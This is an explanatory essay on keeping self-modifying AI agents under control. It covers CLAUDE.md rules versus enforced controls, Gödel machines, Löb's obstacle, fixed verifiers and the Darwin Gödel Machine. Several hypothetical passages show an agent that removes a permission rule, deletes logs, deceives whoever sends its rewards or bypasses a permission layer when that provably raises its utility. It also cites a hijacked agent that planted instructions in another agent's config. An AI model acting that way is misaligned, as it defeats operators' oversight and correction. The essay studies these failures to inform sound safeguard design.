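Developers can set security rules for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in two places. They can write instructions in a file called CLAUDE.md, which the model reads and interprets. They can also use built-in controls, including deny rules that block particular actions before the agent can take them and a sandbox that limits access to files and networks.

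Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, found that only about 4–16% of the security rules identified in 481 public CLAUDE.md files had an equivalent built-in control, depending on how closely the control had to match. A language model classified the rules, and two security practitioners checked a sample. A deny rule can block a particular command, but no built-in control can enforce "never commit secrets or tokens", because the controls match commands and file paths and cannot search the committed text for secrets. The method missed about a third of the security rules in the files, and the percentages do not cover those.

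A matching control also has to be switched on and set correctly. In Claude Code, a list of permitted internet domains does not block other domains unless the user also turns on a strict setting or an administrator locks the list. Settings are also easy to misread. Yan's own reference table at first described one setting as restricting access to folders, when it grants access to more of them. The mistake did not affect the results.

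Yan's study covers which controls exist but does not test whether an agent can edit the settings that hold them. A deny rule in a file the agent can edit would have the same weakness as the folder list in the two-generation example. A settings file also needs protection from other agents on the same computer. Fokou cites a case in which a hijacked GitHub Copilot, another coding agent, wrote malicious instructions into Claude Code's configuration files.

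OpenClaw and OpenParallax both have a file called SOUL.md that describes how the agent should behave. OpenClaw inserts this text into the model's prompt and relies on the model to follow it. According to Ge, OpenClaw can also isolate the agent with Docker, which runs programs in separate containers, but this is off by default. OpenParallax lets the agent read SOUL.md but uses compiled code to block changes to it, and gives the agent no access to the main settings file.

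## The case for letting everything change under proof: the Gödel machine

Locking a component blocks good changes as well as bad ones. In Ganesan's system, for example, no agent could have corrected the reversed scoring range. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes an older design in which a program can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that decides on rewrites. Each rewrite must first pass a proof gate, meaning the program must prove that the rewrite is useful. Schmidhuber named the machine after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a formal system can make statements about itself. The fifth version of the paper, from December 2006, contains the full design.

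### The parts of the machine

The machine runs on a computer that works in steps, from t = 1 to the end of its life at t = T. Everything stored on the computer at step t makes up its state s(t), a string of bits. The world outside also has a state, Env(t). A rule F, built into the hardware, turns one state into the next:

s(t) = F(s(t−1), Env(t−1)).

In s, the variable *time* holds the step number, *x* holds the latest input from the environment, *y* holds the output, such as a control signal for a robot, and *p* holds the software. At the start, p contains a problem solver, which interacts with the environment and may perform quite poorly, and a proof searcher, which looks for useful changes to any part of p.

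A utility function u defines what counts as useful. Schmidhuber's typical choice is the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

u(s, Env) = E[r(time) + … + r(T) | s, Env].

Here r(t) is a number in the machine's input at step t, and E is the average over the ways the environment might behave. Designers can choose another function, such as the worst-case reward, as long as they can express it formally. The function also accounts for the computing resources the machine uses, including those used by the proof search.

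To prove anything about u, the machine needs axioms, which are statements that a proof may use without proving them. Schmidhuber has six kinds:

- Hardware axioms describe F. One example specifies that the instruction pointer, which marks the machine's place in its program, goes up by one at each step unless the program jumps.
- Reward axioms give the value of inputs and the cost of instructions and actions.
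- Environment axioms describe how the world may respond to the machine's outputs. They can be as vague as a list of possible probability distributions.
- Uncertainty and string axioms supply the standard mathematics of probability, arithmetic and strings of bits.
- Initial-state axioms give the contents of s at step 1, including p.
- Utility axioms define u.

The initial-state axioms describe p, which itself contains those axioms. Schmidhuber says this apparent circularity is no fundamental problem, since a program can include code that prints the program.

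### From a proof to a rewrite

The proof searcher runs small programs, called proof techniques, that try to build proofs. A technique can read any part of s, but it can write only to a scratch area and through six special instructions:

1. *get-axiom* adds an axiom to the proof.
2. *apply-rule* applies a rule of inference to two earlier theorems and adds the conclusion. If the rule does not fit, the technique stops.
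3. *state2theorem* reads part of the current state and adds the observed contents as a theorem, with a time attached.
4. *delete-theorem* removes a theorem to free memory.
5. *set-switchprog* copies a program from the scratch area into a variable called *switchprog*. This program is the candidate rewrite.
6. *check* tests whether the last theorem justifies running switchprog and, if so, runs it.

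Only the first three instructions can extend a proof. Each adds an axiom, a valid conclusion or an observation, so any proof a technique builds is valid, though it may be useless.

The theorem that *check* looks for is called a target theorem. It compares two futures from a step t1 in the near future. In one, the machine sets a bit called *switchbit* to 1 and runs switchprog. In the other, the bit stays at 0 and p continues to search for other rewrites. The target theorem is

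u[s(t1) with switchbit = 1, Env(t1)] > u[s(t1) with switchbit = 0, Env(t1)].

The gap between the present and t1 leaves time for the check. If *check* finds a target theorem before the deadline, it sets the bit, waits until t1 has passed and starts switchprog. In the initial software, nothing else can set the bit or start switchprog. Once running, switchprog may rewrite all of p, including the axioms, the proof searcher and *check*.

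Schmidhuber also describes a weaker version that uses ≥ instead of >, so the machine accepts any change it can prove will not make things worse.

### How long the search takes

The searcher gives each proof technique w a starting probability P(w), which is higher for shorter programs. In phase i, it runs each technique whose probability is at least 2^−i for up to 2^i × P(w) steps, then undoes the technique's changes to the scratch area. For example, a technique with probability 1/8 that needs 100 steps succeeds in phase 10, when it has 1,024/8 = 128 steps. The ten phases together take at most 2,046 steps, however many useless techniques the searcher tries.

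Schmidhuber proves that this search takes at most a constant times as long as the fastest suitable technique. But the constant is roughly 1/P(w), which can be very large. If the language has 50 instructions and the technique is 20 instructions long, P(w) is 50^−20, and the bound allows about 10^34 steps even if the technique finishes almost at once. At a billion steps per second, that would take more than 10^17 years.

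A Gödel machine could reduce such a constant by rewriting its searcher, but the original searcher has to find the first rewrite. Schmidhuber suggests giving the machine generally useful theorems as extra axioms so that it does not have to prove them from scratch, but he leaves open which theorems to choose.

### The Global Optimality Theorem

A program that accepts every improvement it finds can get stuck, because a change that helps now may rule out a better one later. Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem is meant to exclude this. It assumes that designers can formalise u and that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they do not contradict each other. Under those assumptions, whenever the machine runs a switchprog because of a target theorem, starting that switchprog has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce another one. The proof has four steps:

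1. At t1 the machine either runs the current switchprog or leaves p as it is.
2. If it leaves p as it is, the search continues. The utility of this option therefore already includes every later switchprog that the search would find and run, as well as the cost of waiting for it.
3. The target theorem ranks running the current switchprog above leaving p as it is.
4. Running it now is therefore better than waiting for any alternative that the search would produce.

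The utility of switching also covers the rest of the machine's life, including any later changes the new software makes to itself. Schmidhuber argues that the machine therefore does not need a second procedure to judge changes to its first one. Proofs about a successor that also relies on proofs may be hard to find, partly because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic.

In the theorem, "globally optimal" means optimal compared with what this searcher would find later from these axioms, not with every possible rewrite. There may be a much better rewrite that the machine never adopts because it cannot prove that the rewrite is better. Schmidhuber replies that people cannot do much either if no proof exists, but people often adopt changes without proof after testing them.

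Another possible objection comes from Rice's theorem, which rules out any general method for deciding non-trivial questions about what programs compute. Schmidhuber considers the theorem irrelevant to a machine that will encounter only a limited number of events in its lifetime. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) similarly concludes that no guarantee of reliability and progress can hold for all self-changes in an unbounded setting, but that designers can recover such guarantees in a bounded one.

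The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but for it to hold in the real world, they must also be true. Suppose the environment axioms state that a robot's battery lasts ten hours when it really lasts six. The axioms do not contradict each other, and the machine can validly prove from them that a nine-hour trip is best, but the robot will run out of power on the way. Schmidhuber suggests that a realistic machine should treat its theorems as probable instead of certain, because physical hardware makes errors, but then the probabilities have to be right.

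### An example with numbers

Schmidhuber's example of a useful rewrite doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher. He argues that it may be easy to prove the rewrite worthwhile if the time it takes is negligible compared with the machine's lifetime. He gives no figures, but a simple case shows what the proof must establish.

Suppose the machine has 1,000,000 steps left and its solver earns one unit of reward every 100 steps. The search runs alongside the solver without slowing it. Nearly all the search time goes into one subroutine, and at its current speed the search will need another 400,000 steps to find a solver that earns one unit every 50 steps. Rewriting the subroutine would stop all work for 1,000 steps and then cut the remaining search to 200,000 steps. For simplicity, assume that installing the better solver takes no steps.

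| Choice at t1 | Reward before the better solver | Reward after it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave p as it is | 4,000 in 400,000 steps | 12,000 in 600,000 steps | 16,000 |
| Double the speed of the subroutine | 2,000 in 200,000 steps | 15,980 in 799,000 steps | 17,980 |

The target theorem is true, because 17,980 is more than 16,000. It would be false if the machine had only 150,000 steps left, because neither search would finish in time and the machine would earn 1,490 with the rewrite and 1,500 without it. The machine earns more with the rewrite only if more than 202,000 steps remain.

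Suppose another switchprog would install a solver that earns one unit every 80 steps, but would delete the proof searcher to make room. After 1,000 steps of installation, the machine would earn about 12,490. The old solver would earn only 10,000 on its own, so a test that compared only the two solvers would accept the change. The target theorem for this switchprog is false, because leaving p as it is would earn 16,000.

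A real machine would not know in advance that its search was going to succeed. If the search never finds a better solver, doubling its speed wastes 1,000 steps and loses 10 units of reward. If q is the probability of success, the rewrite is worthwhile when

1,980q > 10(1 − q),

which means that q must be above about 0.5%. The machine does not need to calculate q, but its axioms must imply that q is high enough.

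In some cases the proof is short. Schmidhuber imagines a machine whose first solver has a very long set-up phase, in a world where repeatedly pressing a lever earns the maximum reward. With simple axioms about that world, the machine can quickly prove that it should abandon the set-up and press the lever. It is much harder to prove that a change to a coding agent's prompt will help on future software projects, because nobody has accurate axioms for the language model or the projects. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, say such proofs are difficult to obtain in learning systems evaluated on noisy data, and accept changes on statistical evidence instead.

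### The argument against a fixed core

Schmidhuber objects to fixed software mainly because it can be slow. AIXI(t,l), an earlier general problem solver by Marcus Hutter, has a proof searcher that it cannot modify. After a long set-up phase, it may have to run up to 2^l programs before each action, where l is the maximum program length in bits. For l = 100, that is about 10^30 programs. AIXI(t,l) could not replace this procedure with a faster one, even if the faster one were easy to prove better. Schmidhuber says such designs are typically slowed by a factor of far more than 10^1000. A Gödel machine can remove a slowdown once it has proved that doing so is worthwhile.

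He also claims that the Global Optimality Theorem depends on there being no unmodifiable software. This seems too strong. The four steps of the proof would still work if designers locked part of p, since the machine would still compare switching now with continuing to search. The lock would only rule out some rewrites, and the machine would lose whatever it could have gained from them. That loss could be huge for a proof searcher, which does most of the computing, but small for a short program that checks permissions. The argument is therefore much stronger against locking the improvement procedure than against locking the safeguards around it.

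Although the machine has no fixed software, Schmidhuber argues that it would not replace u with a function that returns huge rewards for nothing, because any proof in favour of the replacement has to use the present u. Suppose that the machine can expect 16,000 units of reward if it leaves p as it is, and that a switchprog would install a new utility function that always returns one million. Earning real reward would not raise the new software's utility, so it might collect only 500 units. The target theorem compares those 500 units, not the million, with 16,000, so it is false.

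A Gödel machine could make a rewrite that raised a stored score only if it proved that the rewrite also raised expected reward. EURISKO had no such requirement to stop H59, the rule that inflated its own score.

Changing u can still be an improvement as measured by the present u. For example, the machine might replace u with a function that leads to the same decisions but is faster to calculate. It could also replace its axioms with more convenient theorems derived from them. If repeating one simple action for ever earned the most reward, it might even delete its proof searcher.

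This protects u from unjustified changes, but u may have been the wrong function from the start. In one result in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, a system's true score falls because a proxy differs from the real objective, even though the system never changes its goals. A Gödel machine's reward input can be such a proxy. If the machine can prove that it will get more reward by deceiving the person who sends the rewards than by doing the task, the target theorem for that plan is true.

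### What stays fixed anyway

The software can change completely, but the design depends on several things that it cannot rewrite:

- **The transition function.** F is part of the hardware. The machine can add to its hardware, and Schmidhuber imagines one that spends ten years of a hundred-year life building faster computers. F still governs the steps by which the original computer does this.
- **The clock.** The hardware advances *time*, and no switchprog can write to it. The deadline t1 would mean little if the software could turn the clock back.
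- **The inputs.** No switchprog can write to x, through which rewards arrive. In one of Schmidhuber's example axioms, total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular bits are both 1, and only external inputs can change those bits. The software does choose when to request an input, and its outputs can affect what the environment sends.
- **The truth of the axioms.** The machine can edit the text of an axiom, but the edit does not change how the hardware or the world behaves.

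The first three belong to the immutable core. The fourth is an assumption that every proof depends on, and no access control can enforce it.

Rewriting its software also cannot remove the limits on what the machine can compute. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) treats both the program and the proof searcher as changeable state. If the machine's search, execution and interaction with the environment are computable from a given set of resources, one fixed procedure with those resources can simulate the whole series of rewrites. A Gödel machine may become much faster at a task, but a proof that a rewrite raises u does not show that the machine can solve problems beyond that limit.

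An implementation needs more fixed parts than the theory does. In *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Bas Steunebrink of Schmidhuber's group discussed his attempt to build a Gödel machine. In his design, a scheduler divides time between the solver and the searcher, and the searcher can rewrite the scheduler too. All three were to run on Sleight, a virtual machine that lets programs inspect and change their own code while they run. On an ordinary desktop computer, programs had about 50 million opportunities per second to do so. A program could easily cripple itself but could not crash the virtual machine.

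In theory, the interpreter that runs a program could itself run on another interpreter, and so on without end, so that the program could modify each one in turn. Steunebrink pointed out that a practical version of this tower needs a top interpreter whose internal state no program can reach. Sleight imitates the tower with a single interpreter and a stack of saved states. The virtual machine is itself software, so such an implementation adds software to the immutable core.

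The Gödel machine was still unfinished at the time of the interview. Steunebrink was not optimistic that people could start one and leave it to improve. He thought they might need to spend a lot of time with such systems, test them occasionally and correct them.

### Comparison with fixed evaluators and permissions

| Part | Design with a fixed core | Gödel machine |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | Operators can change the evaluator, but the agent cannot | The machine can replace u if the present u favours the change |
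| Source of the score | Test results from a protected evaluator | Reward inputs from outside |
| Selection rule | A fixed script compares scores | *check* requires a proof, but a proven rewrite can replace *check* |
| Permission layer | A separate process blocks forbidden actions | The design does not require one |
| Monitor and log | Both stay outside the agent's reach | The design does not require either |
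| Correction of mistakes | Operators repair the part and rescore old versions | Schmidhuber describes no procedure for operators to do this |

The two designs handle evaluation more similarly than Schmidhuber's rejection of unmodifiable software suggests, because both rely on a score that the agent cannot write directly. The Gödel machine can change how it calculates and predicts reward, but the rewards still come from outside.

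They differ much more on permissions. Suppose a coding agent built as a Gödel machine earns one unit of reward for each bug it fixes, and its software includes a rule against reading the user's home folder. If the machine can prove that removing the rule will let it fix five more bugs and lose less than five units of reward in the process, it will remove the rule. To prevent this, designers could add a penalty to u for reading the folder. The penalty would have to outweigh the gain in every situation the machine might face, and the designers would need a similar penalty for every other action they wanted to forbid.

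The machine could also delete a log. Writing entries takes time, which u takes into account, so a log that earns no reward provably lowers u. Under the weaker target theorem, the machine could delete a log even if keeping it took no time, because the deletion would not lower u.

Designers could instead run a Gödel machine behind a permission layer on a separate computer. The layer would be part of the machine's environment, and the environment axioms would describe which actions the layer blocks. The machine could still rewrite all of its own software, and the Global Optimality Theorem would still apply. But the layer would have to withstand the machine's actions as well as its self-edits, because the machine would run any plan to bypass the layer that provably raised u.

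### Axioms and utility as read-only data

A recent version of the design appears to add a small fixed core. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) start with a program that reads its own source code, simulates itself for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and writes a successor. To turn it into a Gödel machine, they add the axioms and the utility function as "read-only" parameters and replace the evaluator with one that accepts a change only if the simulation contains a valid proof of a target theorem whose deadline has not passed. They argue that this program makes the same sequence of rewrites as a Gödel machine with the same axioms and utility function.

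If the parameters really were read-only, the machine could no longer replace its axioms with more convenient theorems or u with a better function. The standard for accepting a change would stay the same, but only as long as the software used it. The evaluator's code could still change, so a rewrite could leave the read-only data intact and install an evaluator that never reads it, much as an agent can bypass an unmodified permission checker by deleting the call to it.

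Zhang and colleagues claim less than "read-only" suggests. They explain that the text of the axioms is in the part of the program that can change, so only the evaluator protects it, as in Schmidhuber's design. The program cannot rewrite the rewards from outside. The list of fixed parts therefore stays almost the same.

They also argue that no safety rule written into such a program is guaranteed to last. The program can replace even the code that does the rewriting by storing a new version as data, passing control to it, and then overwriting the old code. Their proof that a program can reach any source code this way uses an evaluator that accepts every change. It therefore shows that the architecture does not protect a safety rule, but not that a machine that strictly requires proof for each change would ever remove one.

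Their claims about optimality are harder to reconcile. According to one theorem, every accepted rewrite is globally optimal in Schmidhuber's sense. Elsewhere, they write that a self-improving program of this general kind inevitably gives up global optimality and only approaches it as the simulation limit grows. Both claims can be true only if the second refers to the general program without the proof-based evaluator, or to a stronger kind of optimality.

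Zhang and colleagues propose fixed safeguards outside the program. A human should be able to veto self-changes, outside auditors should inspect the process periodically, and the equipment that enforces the veto should be physically and administratively beyond the program's reach. The veto would cover even changes that the machine had proved useful, because such a proof does not show that the utility function includes everything people care about.

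## Whether a proof-based agent can trust its rewritten self

A Gödel machine can replace its own proof checker, and every later rewrite must then pass the new one. Before making this change, the machine usually has to prove that the new checker will not approve harmful rewrites. Löb's theorem, published in 1955, makes this difficult even when the new checker is an exact copy of the old one.

### Löb's theorem

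Let T be a formal theory that includes ordinary arithmetic. A formal theory is a set of axioms and rules of inference that a computer can apply. A proof in T is a string of symbols, and such strings can be encoded as numbers, so T can express facts about its own proofs as facts about numbers. For any sentence P, □P stands for the sentence "T contains a proof of P".

People who rely on T assume that whatever it proves is true, or □P → P for every sentence P. Logicians call this property soundness. Löb's theorem limits how much of it T can establish:

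If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

In other words, T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only for sentences that T proves anyway. The proof of the theorem uses three facts about □:

- If T proves P, then T also proves □P, because T can verify a finished proof line by line.
- T proves that □(P → Q) and □P together imply □Q, because joining the two proofs gives a proof of Q.
- T proves □P → □□P, which is the first fact carried out inside T.

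It also uses a sentence L that refers to itself. Gödel's methods make it possible to construct L so that T proves

L ↔ (□L → P).

L therefore means "if T proves this sentence, then P is true". Now suppose that T proves □P → P.

1. T proves L → (□L → P), which is one half of the definition of L.
2. By the first two facts, T also proves □L → (□□L → □P).
3. The third fact gives □L → □□L. Together with step 2, this gives □L → □P.
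4. Since T proves □P → P, step 3 leads to □L → P.
5. Step 4 is the right-hand side of the definition of L, so T proves L.
6. By the first fact, T then proves □L, and step 4 gives P.

If P is the false sentence 0 = 1, then □P → P amounts to "T does not prove 0 = 1", or "T is consistent". By Löb's theorem, if T proves that it is consistent, it also proves 0 = 1. A consistent theory of this kind therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

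### Two agents and a greenhouse

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies self-modifying agents whose decision systems approve the construction of very similar agents. These are called tiling agents because the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. Löb's theorem creates a difficulty, known as the Löbian obstacle, for the most straightforward way to build such an agent from formal logic.

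*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) shows the obstacle in an agent with three parts. A fallback policy supplies a default action. A suggester, which may be clever but isn't fully trusted, proposes another action with a proof in T that this action is at least as good as the default. A verifier checks the proof. The agent takes the proposed action if the proof is valid and the default action otherwise.

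Suppose that agent A controls the heating in a greenhouse. It can choose any whole number of degrees from 0 to 30°C, and its default is 18. Let G(x) mean "x degrees is at least as good for the plants as 18 degrees". A is considering whether to replace itself with B, which has a better suggester but the same default, verifier and theory. To approve B, A has to prove G(b), where b is the temperature that B will choose. A can read B's code and reason as follows:

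1. B chooses b only if b is 18 or B's verifier has accepted a proof of G(b).
2. If b is 18, G(b) is true.
3. If not, T contains a proof of G(b), so □G(b) is true.
4. Therefore G(b) is true.

To complete step 4, A needs □G(b) → G(b). A does not know which temperature B will choose, so it needs □G(x) → G(x) for every temperature x. By Löb's theorem, T can prove all these statements only if it also proves G(x) for every x, including 0. But G(0) says that freezing the plants is at least as good as keeping them at 18 degrees. If T's axioms about the greenhouse are true, T does not prove this, so A cannot complete step 4. A cannot even rule out that B will choose 0 degrees, because a proof that T never proves G(0) would also prove that T is consistent, and a consistent T cannot prove its own consistency.

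A could keep B as an assistant and check each of its proofs. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine that knows its assistant reasons correctly in the same system, but cannot act on the assistant's results until it has checked every line. Checking proofs works for individual results, but A cannot check anything once B has replaced it. A therefore needs to approve in advance every judgement B might make, which Weaver considers a harder problem.

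Limiting the length of proofs does not remove the obstacle. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives a bounded form of Löb's theorem, following work by Critch in 2019. Let P(k) be a statement that depends on a number k. Suppose T proves, for all k above some threshold, that if P(k) has a proof of length at most k, then P(k) is true. Then, for every large enough k, T has a proof of P(k) of length at most k. With one fixed limit, A could in principle examine every proof that B might accept, but this is impractical even for short proofs, because an alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 10^170 strings of length 100.

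### The cost of simply adding trust

A designer might add to T an axiom that T is sound. The stronger theory proves the soundness of T but not its own, so A and B face the same obstacle if they both use it. A designer could instead give a theory an axiom that it is itself sound, but by Löb's theorem that theory would prove everything, including 0 = 1.

Fallenstein and Soares use the procrastination paradox to show how such trust can also go wrong outside formal logic. An agent's only goal is for someone to press a button eventually. At each step it can press the button or wait, and waiting leaves its code unchanged. The agent reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or find a good argument that the button will still get pressed later, so waiting seems safe. The next version is in the same situation and reasons the same way, so the agent never presses the button.

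An agent that uses ZFC, the standard set theory, avoids this mistake because it cannot assume that its next version's argument will be correct. It therefore cannot justify waiting, and it presses the button if that is its default action. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that a good solution to the Löbian obstacle must not bring back the procrastination paradox.

### Whether the obstacle defeats the Gödel machine

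Fallenstein and Soares argue that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine faces the obstacle in evaluating both the rewrite and its current software. Its target theorem requires a proof that rewriting is better than leaving the software as it is. If the rewrite produces another Gödel machine with the same axioms, the present machine cannot prove that the new one's proofs will be sound. It also cannot prove that its current software is consistent. An inconsistent machine can prove any statement, so it might accept any plan, and by luck that could be the best possible one. The present machine cannot rule this out, so it cannot prove that the rewrite is strictly better than keeping its current software.

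Neither problem would make a Gödel machine accept a bad rewrite. The Global Optimality Theorem still applies to any rewrite the machine accepts, as long as the machine's axioms are true. However, the machine may accept very few rewrites.

The objection also does not prove that a Gödel machine can never rewrite itself. A target theorem concerns one rewrite, and some rewrites can be justified without relying on the soundness of later proofs. In Schmidhuber's lever example, the rewrite deletes the proof searcher and presses a lever that earns the maximum reward. Because the new program does not check any proofs, the machine can work out from the program's code what it will earn. No alternative can earn more than the maximum, even if the old software is inconsistent. If the machine can also prove that keeping the old software would lose at least one press, it has its target theorem.

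The same is true of a rewrite that provably leaves every later output unchanged but uses less computation. The machine would get the same rewards with or without the rewrite, whatever those rewards are, so it does not need to know whether its later proofs would be sound.

Doubling the speed of the proof searcher is harder to justify, because the benefit comes from what the searcher finds sooner. If the machine cannot predict what that will be, it has to assume soundness, meaning that a solver with a valid proof really is better. A machine that can predict the better solver can often install it immediately, so it has less need for a faster search. The obstacle is therefore most serious for rewrites of the improvement procedure, where Schmidhuber's case against fixed software is strongest.

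Designers could make the proofs easier by comparing each rewrite with a simple default, such as doing nothing, instead of with continued search. The machine would then lose the guarantee of global optimality.

### Changing the theory at each rewrite

One reply is to give each successor a weaker theory than its parent's. T(0) is ZFC, and T(n+1) is T(n) plus axioms stating that whatever T(n) proves is true. If A reasons in T(7) and B in T(6), A can complete step 4 of the greenhouse argument, because the axioms of T(7) include the soundness of T(6).

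However, this method allows only a finite number of rewrites. After seven, the agent reaches T(0) and cannot use it to justify another. Starting at T(1,000) would allow 1,000 rewrites, but an agent that rewrote itself ten times a day would use them up in 100 days.

Fallenstein found a sequence in which the numbers go up instead, so an agent can justify rewrites indefinitely. Each theory asserts that the next is sound, but only for statements that a condition holds at every step, where a computer can check any given step. "The agent never overheats the greenhouse" could have this form, but "someone will eventually press the button" does not. Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to agents that maximise a sum of future rewards in which later rewards count for less, provided a computer can calculate the rewards and their weights, but the method does not cover every goal a designer might choose.

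Weaver lets an agent act once it has proved either P or "P is assertible", where "assertible" means that there is a perfect justification for asserting P. His system can prove that all its theorems are assertible without violating Löb's theorem, because it has no general rule that leads from "P is assertible" to P.

To justify a series of rewrites, Weaver requires the first agent to prove that its goal is assertible κ(1) times over, the second κ(2) times, and so on, with each number one less than the one before. The numbers have no definite values, so the series never has to end. But designers must accept a much less direct statement than "this action achieves the goal". Weaver admits that the system is nonstandard, and he thinks any solution to the problem as currently posed will probably have this drawback.

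*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) also avoids the obstacle by weakening what agents believe about their own beliefs. In its model, agents do not always know whether they know something.

### Trust based on probabilities

Another reply is that an agent does not need certainty. A 99.9% probability that B's proofs are correct may be enough for A to approve B. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoning. But avoiding the theorem does not guarantee sensible behaviour. According to Fallenstein and Soares, an early system by Christiano and colleagues that used probabilities instead of proofs was subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

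Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketch tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. Their first agent starts by choosing a policy that specifies a response to every possible observation. They assume that utility depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. Any policy that includes self-modification then has an equally good counterpart that behaves the same way without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. But this agent makes only one decision, so it has no later version to trust.

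Their second agent chooses each action separately. For this agent, they also assume that if a complete policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each action in it will look at least as good as the agent's own choice. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because it nearly assumes that the agent trusts its own decisions, which is what they wanted to explain.

These results show when an agent has no motive to change itself, which would help preserve safeguards. They are less useful for understanding how an agent could approve improvements, because the agents in the theorems already find the best choice by their own standards and don't need the faster or better software that a real agent might want.

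### A small checker that never changes

Weaver suggests a simpler solution, restricting which parts of its source code a machine may rewrite. The greenhouse agent could replace its suggester but not its verifier. A poor suggester might fail to find good temperatures, but the verifier would reject its invalid proofs. The agent never has to prove that T is sound, because its operators decide at the start to rely on T, and that decision covers every later suggester.

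This arrangement works in mathematics. *Formalizing Size-Optimal Sorting Networks* (2015) follows the de Bruijn criterion, which requires that a small independent program can check every computer-generated proof. Sorting networks are fixed sequences of comparisons that sort a list, and a large search for them produced a 27 GB log with evidence for about 70 million steps. The project extracted its checker from a proof in Coq, a program for writing and checking formal proofs. The checker treats the log as untrusted, so nobody has to trust the much more complicated search.

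This solution requires an immutable core that includes the verifier, the axioms of T and the definition of G. G must be fixed because an agent that could redefine "good for the plants" could prove that 0 degrees qualifies. The connection between the verifier and the heater also needs protection, or the agent could change the temperature without a proof. The verifier must therefore meet the same three requirements as a reference monitor.

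The agent could still speed up its proof search, which usually takes far longer than checking a proof, so it would avoid much of the disadvantage that Schmidhuber associates with fixed software. But it could not adopt stronger axioms, so improvements that cannot be proved in T would be unavailable until an operator changed T.

A fixed verifier may also contain a bug. *Specifying verified x86 software from scratch* (2019) points out that a faulty theorem prover may be able to use its own bug to prove that it has no bug. If prover A proves that prover B is correct, people still have to trust A, even when A and B are the same program. The goal of the paper's project, Metamath Zero, is for people to have to trust only a small verifier and the statement of what makes it correct.

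A fixed verifier can approve more powerful ones. *Metamath Zero* (2019) describes Milawa, in which a simple verifier proves a stronger one correct, the stronger one does the same for a third, and so on. Löb's theorem does not prevent this if "correct" means only that the simple verifier could also have proved everything the stronger one accepts, not that those statements are true. People still have to trust the first verifier, but they can gain speed without having to take any more code on trust.

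### What could be proved about a language-model agent

Even without the obstacle from Löb's theorem, an agent would need to prove facts about its surroundings. In Fallenstein and Soares's argument, A has to prove what will happen after it installs B, and that B's default will do at least as well as A's. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) shows that causal graphs with a particular structure allow such proofs, but nobody has such a precise description of a coding agent's surroundings.

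Proofs about the agent's ordinary code are more realistic, as a few possible changes show:

| Change | What a proof might establish | What would remain unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a file-search tool | The new tool returns the same results in fewer steps | Whether the agent will fix more bugs |
| Rewrite the control loop | The loop stops within 18 turns and checks permission before every action | Whether 18 turns are better than 12 |
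| Edit the prompt | The new prompt contains a required rule | Whether the model will follow the rule |
| Retrain the model | The new model gives certain answers to a fixed list of questions, if its runs are repeatable | How it will answer other questions |

The control loop is a good candidate for proof because its permission check can work regardless of what the model outputs. The proof can treat the model as a source of arbitrary text, so it still holds after the prompt or weights change. The proof would show that the change is harmless in one specific respect, which is much easier than showing that the agent will do better work. The proof applies only as long as the control loop and the permission check still match its description of them.

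A repeatable test run can serve as a proof about the tests it covers, but extending the result to future tasks takes statistical evidence. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that proofs about an environment are no more reliable than statistical calculations, because such proofs rest on assumed probabilities. This objection is strong against proofs that a change will be useful in the world, but weaker against proofs about code, which the agent can read exactly. Fallenstein and Soares similarly consider formal logic a poor tool for reasoning about the physical environment but a natural one for reasoning about a successor's source code.

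Recent machine-checked work has mostly covered mathematical models of self-improvement. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (May 2026) proves parts of its theory in Lean, another proof assistant, but some standard results it uses still lack formal proofs. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026), whose Lean files date from October, has a machine-checked proof that its method for discarding candidates keeps the first correct solution. Its formalisation is also incomplete.

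*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (July 2026) tested agents that rewrite their own code while Lean, which stays fixed, checks their proofs. The agents developed better ways to check the names of existing theorems and repair failed proofs. They improved substantially but remained well below the best hand-designed systems. One of those systems, which used a different underlying model, scored 99.2% on the miniF2F test of formal mathematics. Lean verified the theorems that the agents proved, but the evidence for each change to an agent's own code was still its test results.

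## The case for accepting changes on measured results

Nobody can prove in advance that a new prompt or tool will help a coding agent. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool for running tests, which seems certain to help but may confuse the agent if it was designed for a different setup. The paper proposes building the changed agent, running it on a benchmark and using the results to decide whether to accept the change.

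A statistical gate accepts changes based on measured results. It lets the agent change any part of its harness whose effects show up in tests, and nobody has to write axioms for the language model. But test results come from a limited number of tasks and vary from run to run, so the gate will sometimes accept a change that does nothing or makes the agent worse.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent, a Python program built around a language model with frozen weights. The agent has two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and editing files. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of bug-fixing tasks from real Python projects, each iteration goes through these steps:

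1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions. A higher score makes a version more likely to become a parent, and a larger number of working children makes it less likely. Every version keeps some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark runs and proposes a new feature. It then receives that proposal as a programming task and edits its own code to produce a child.
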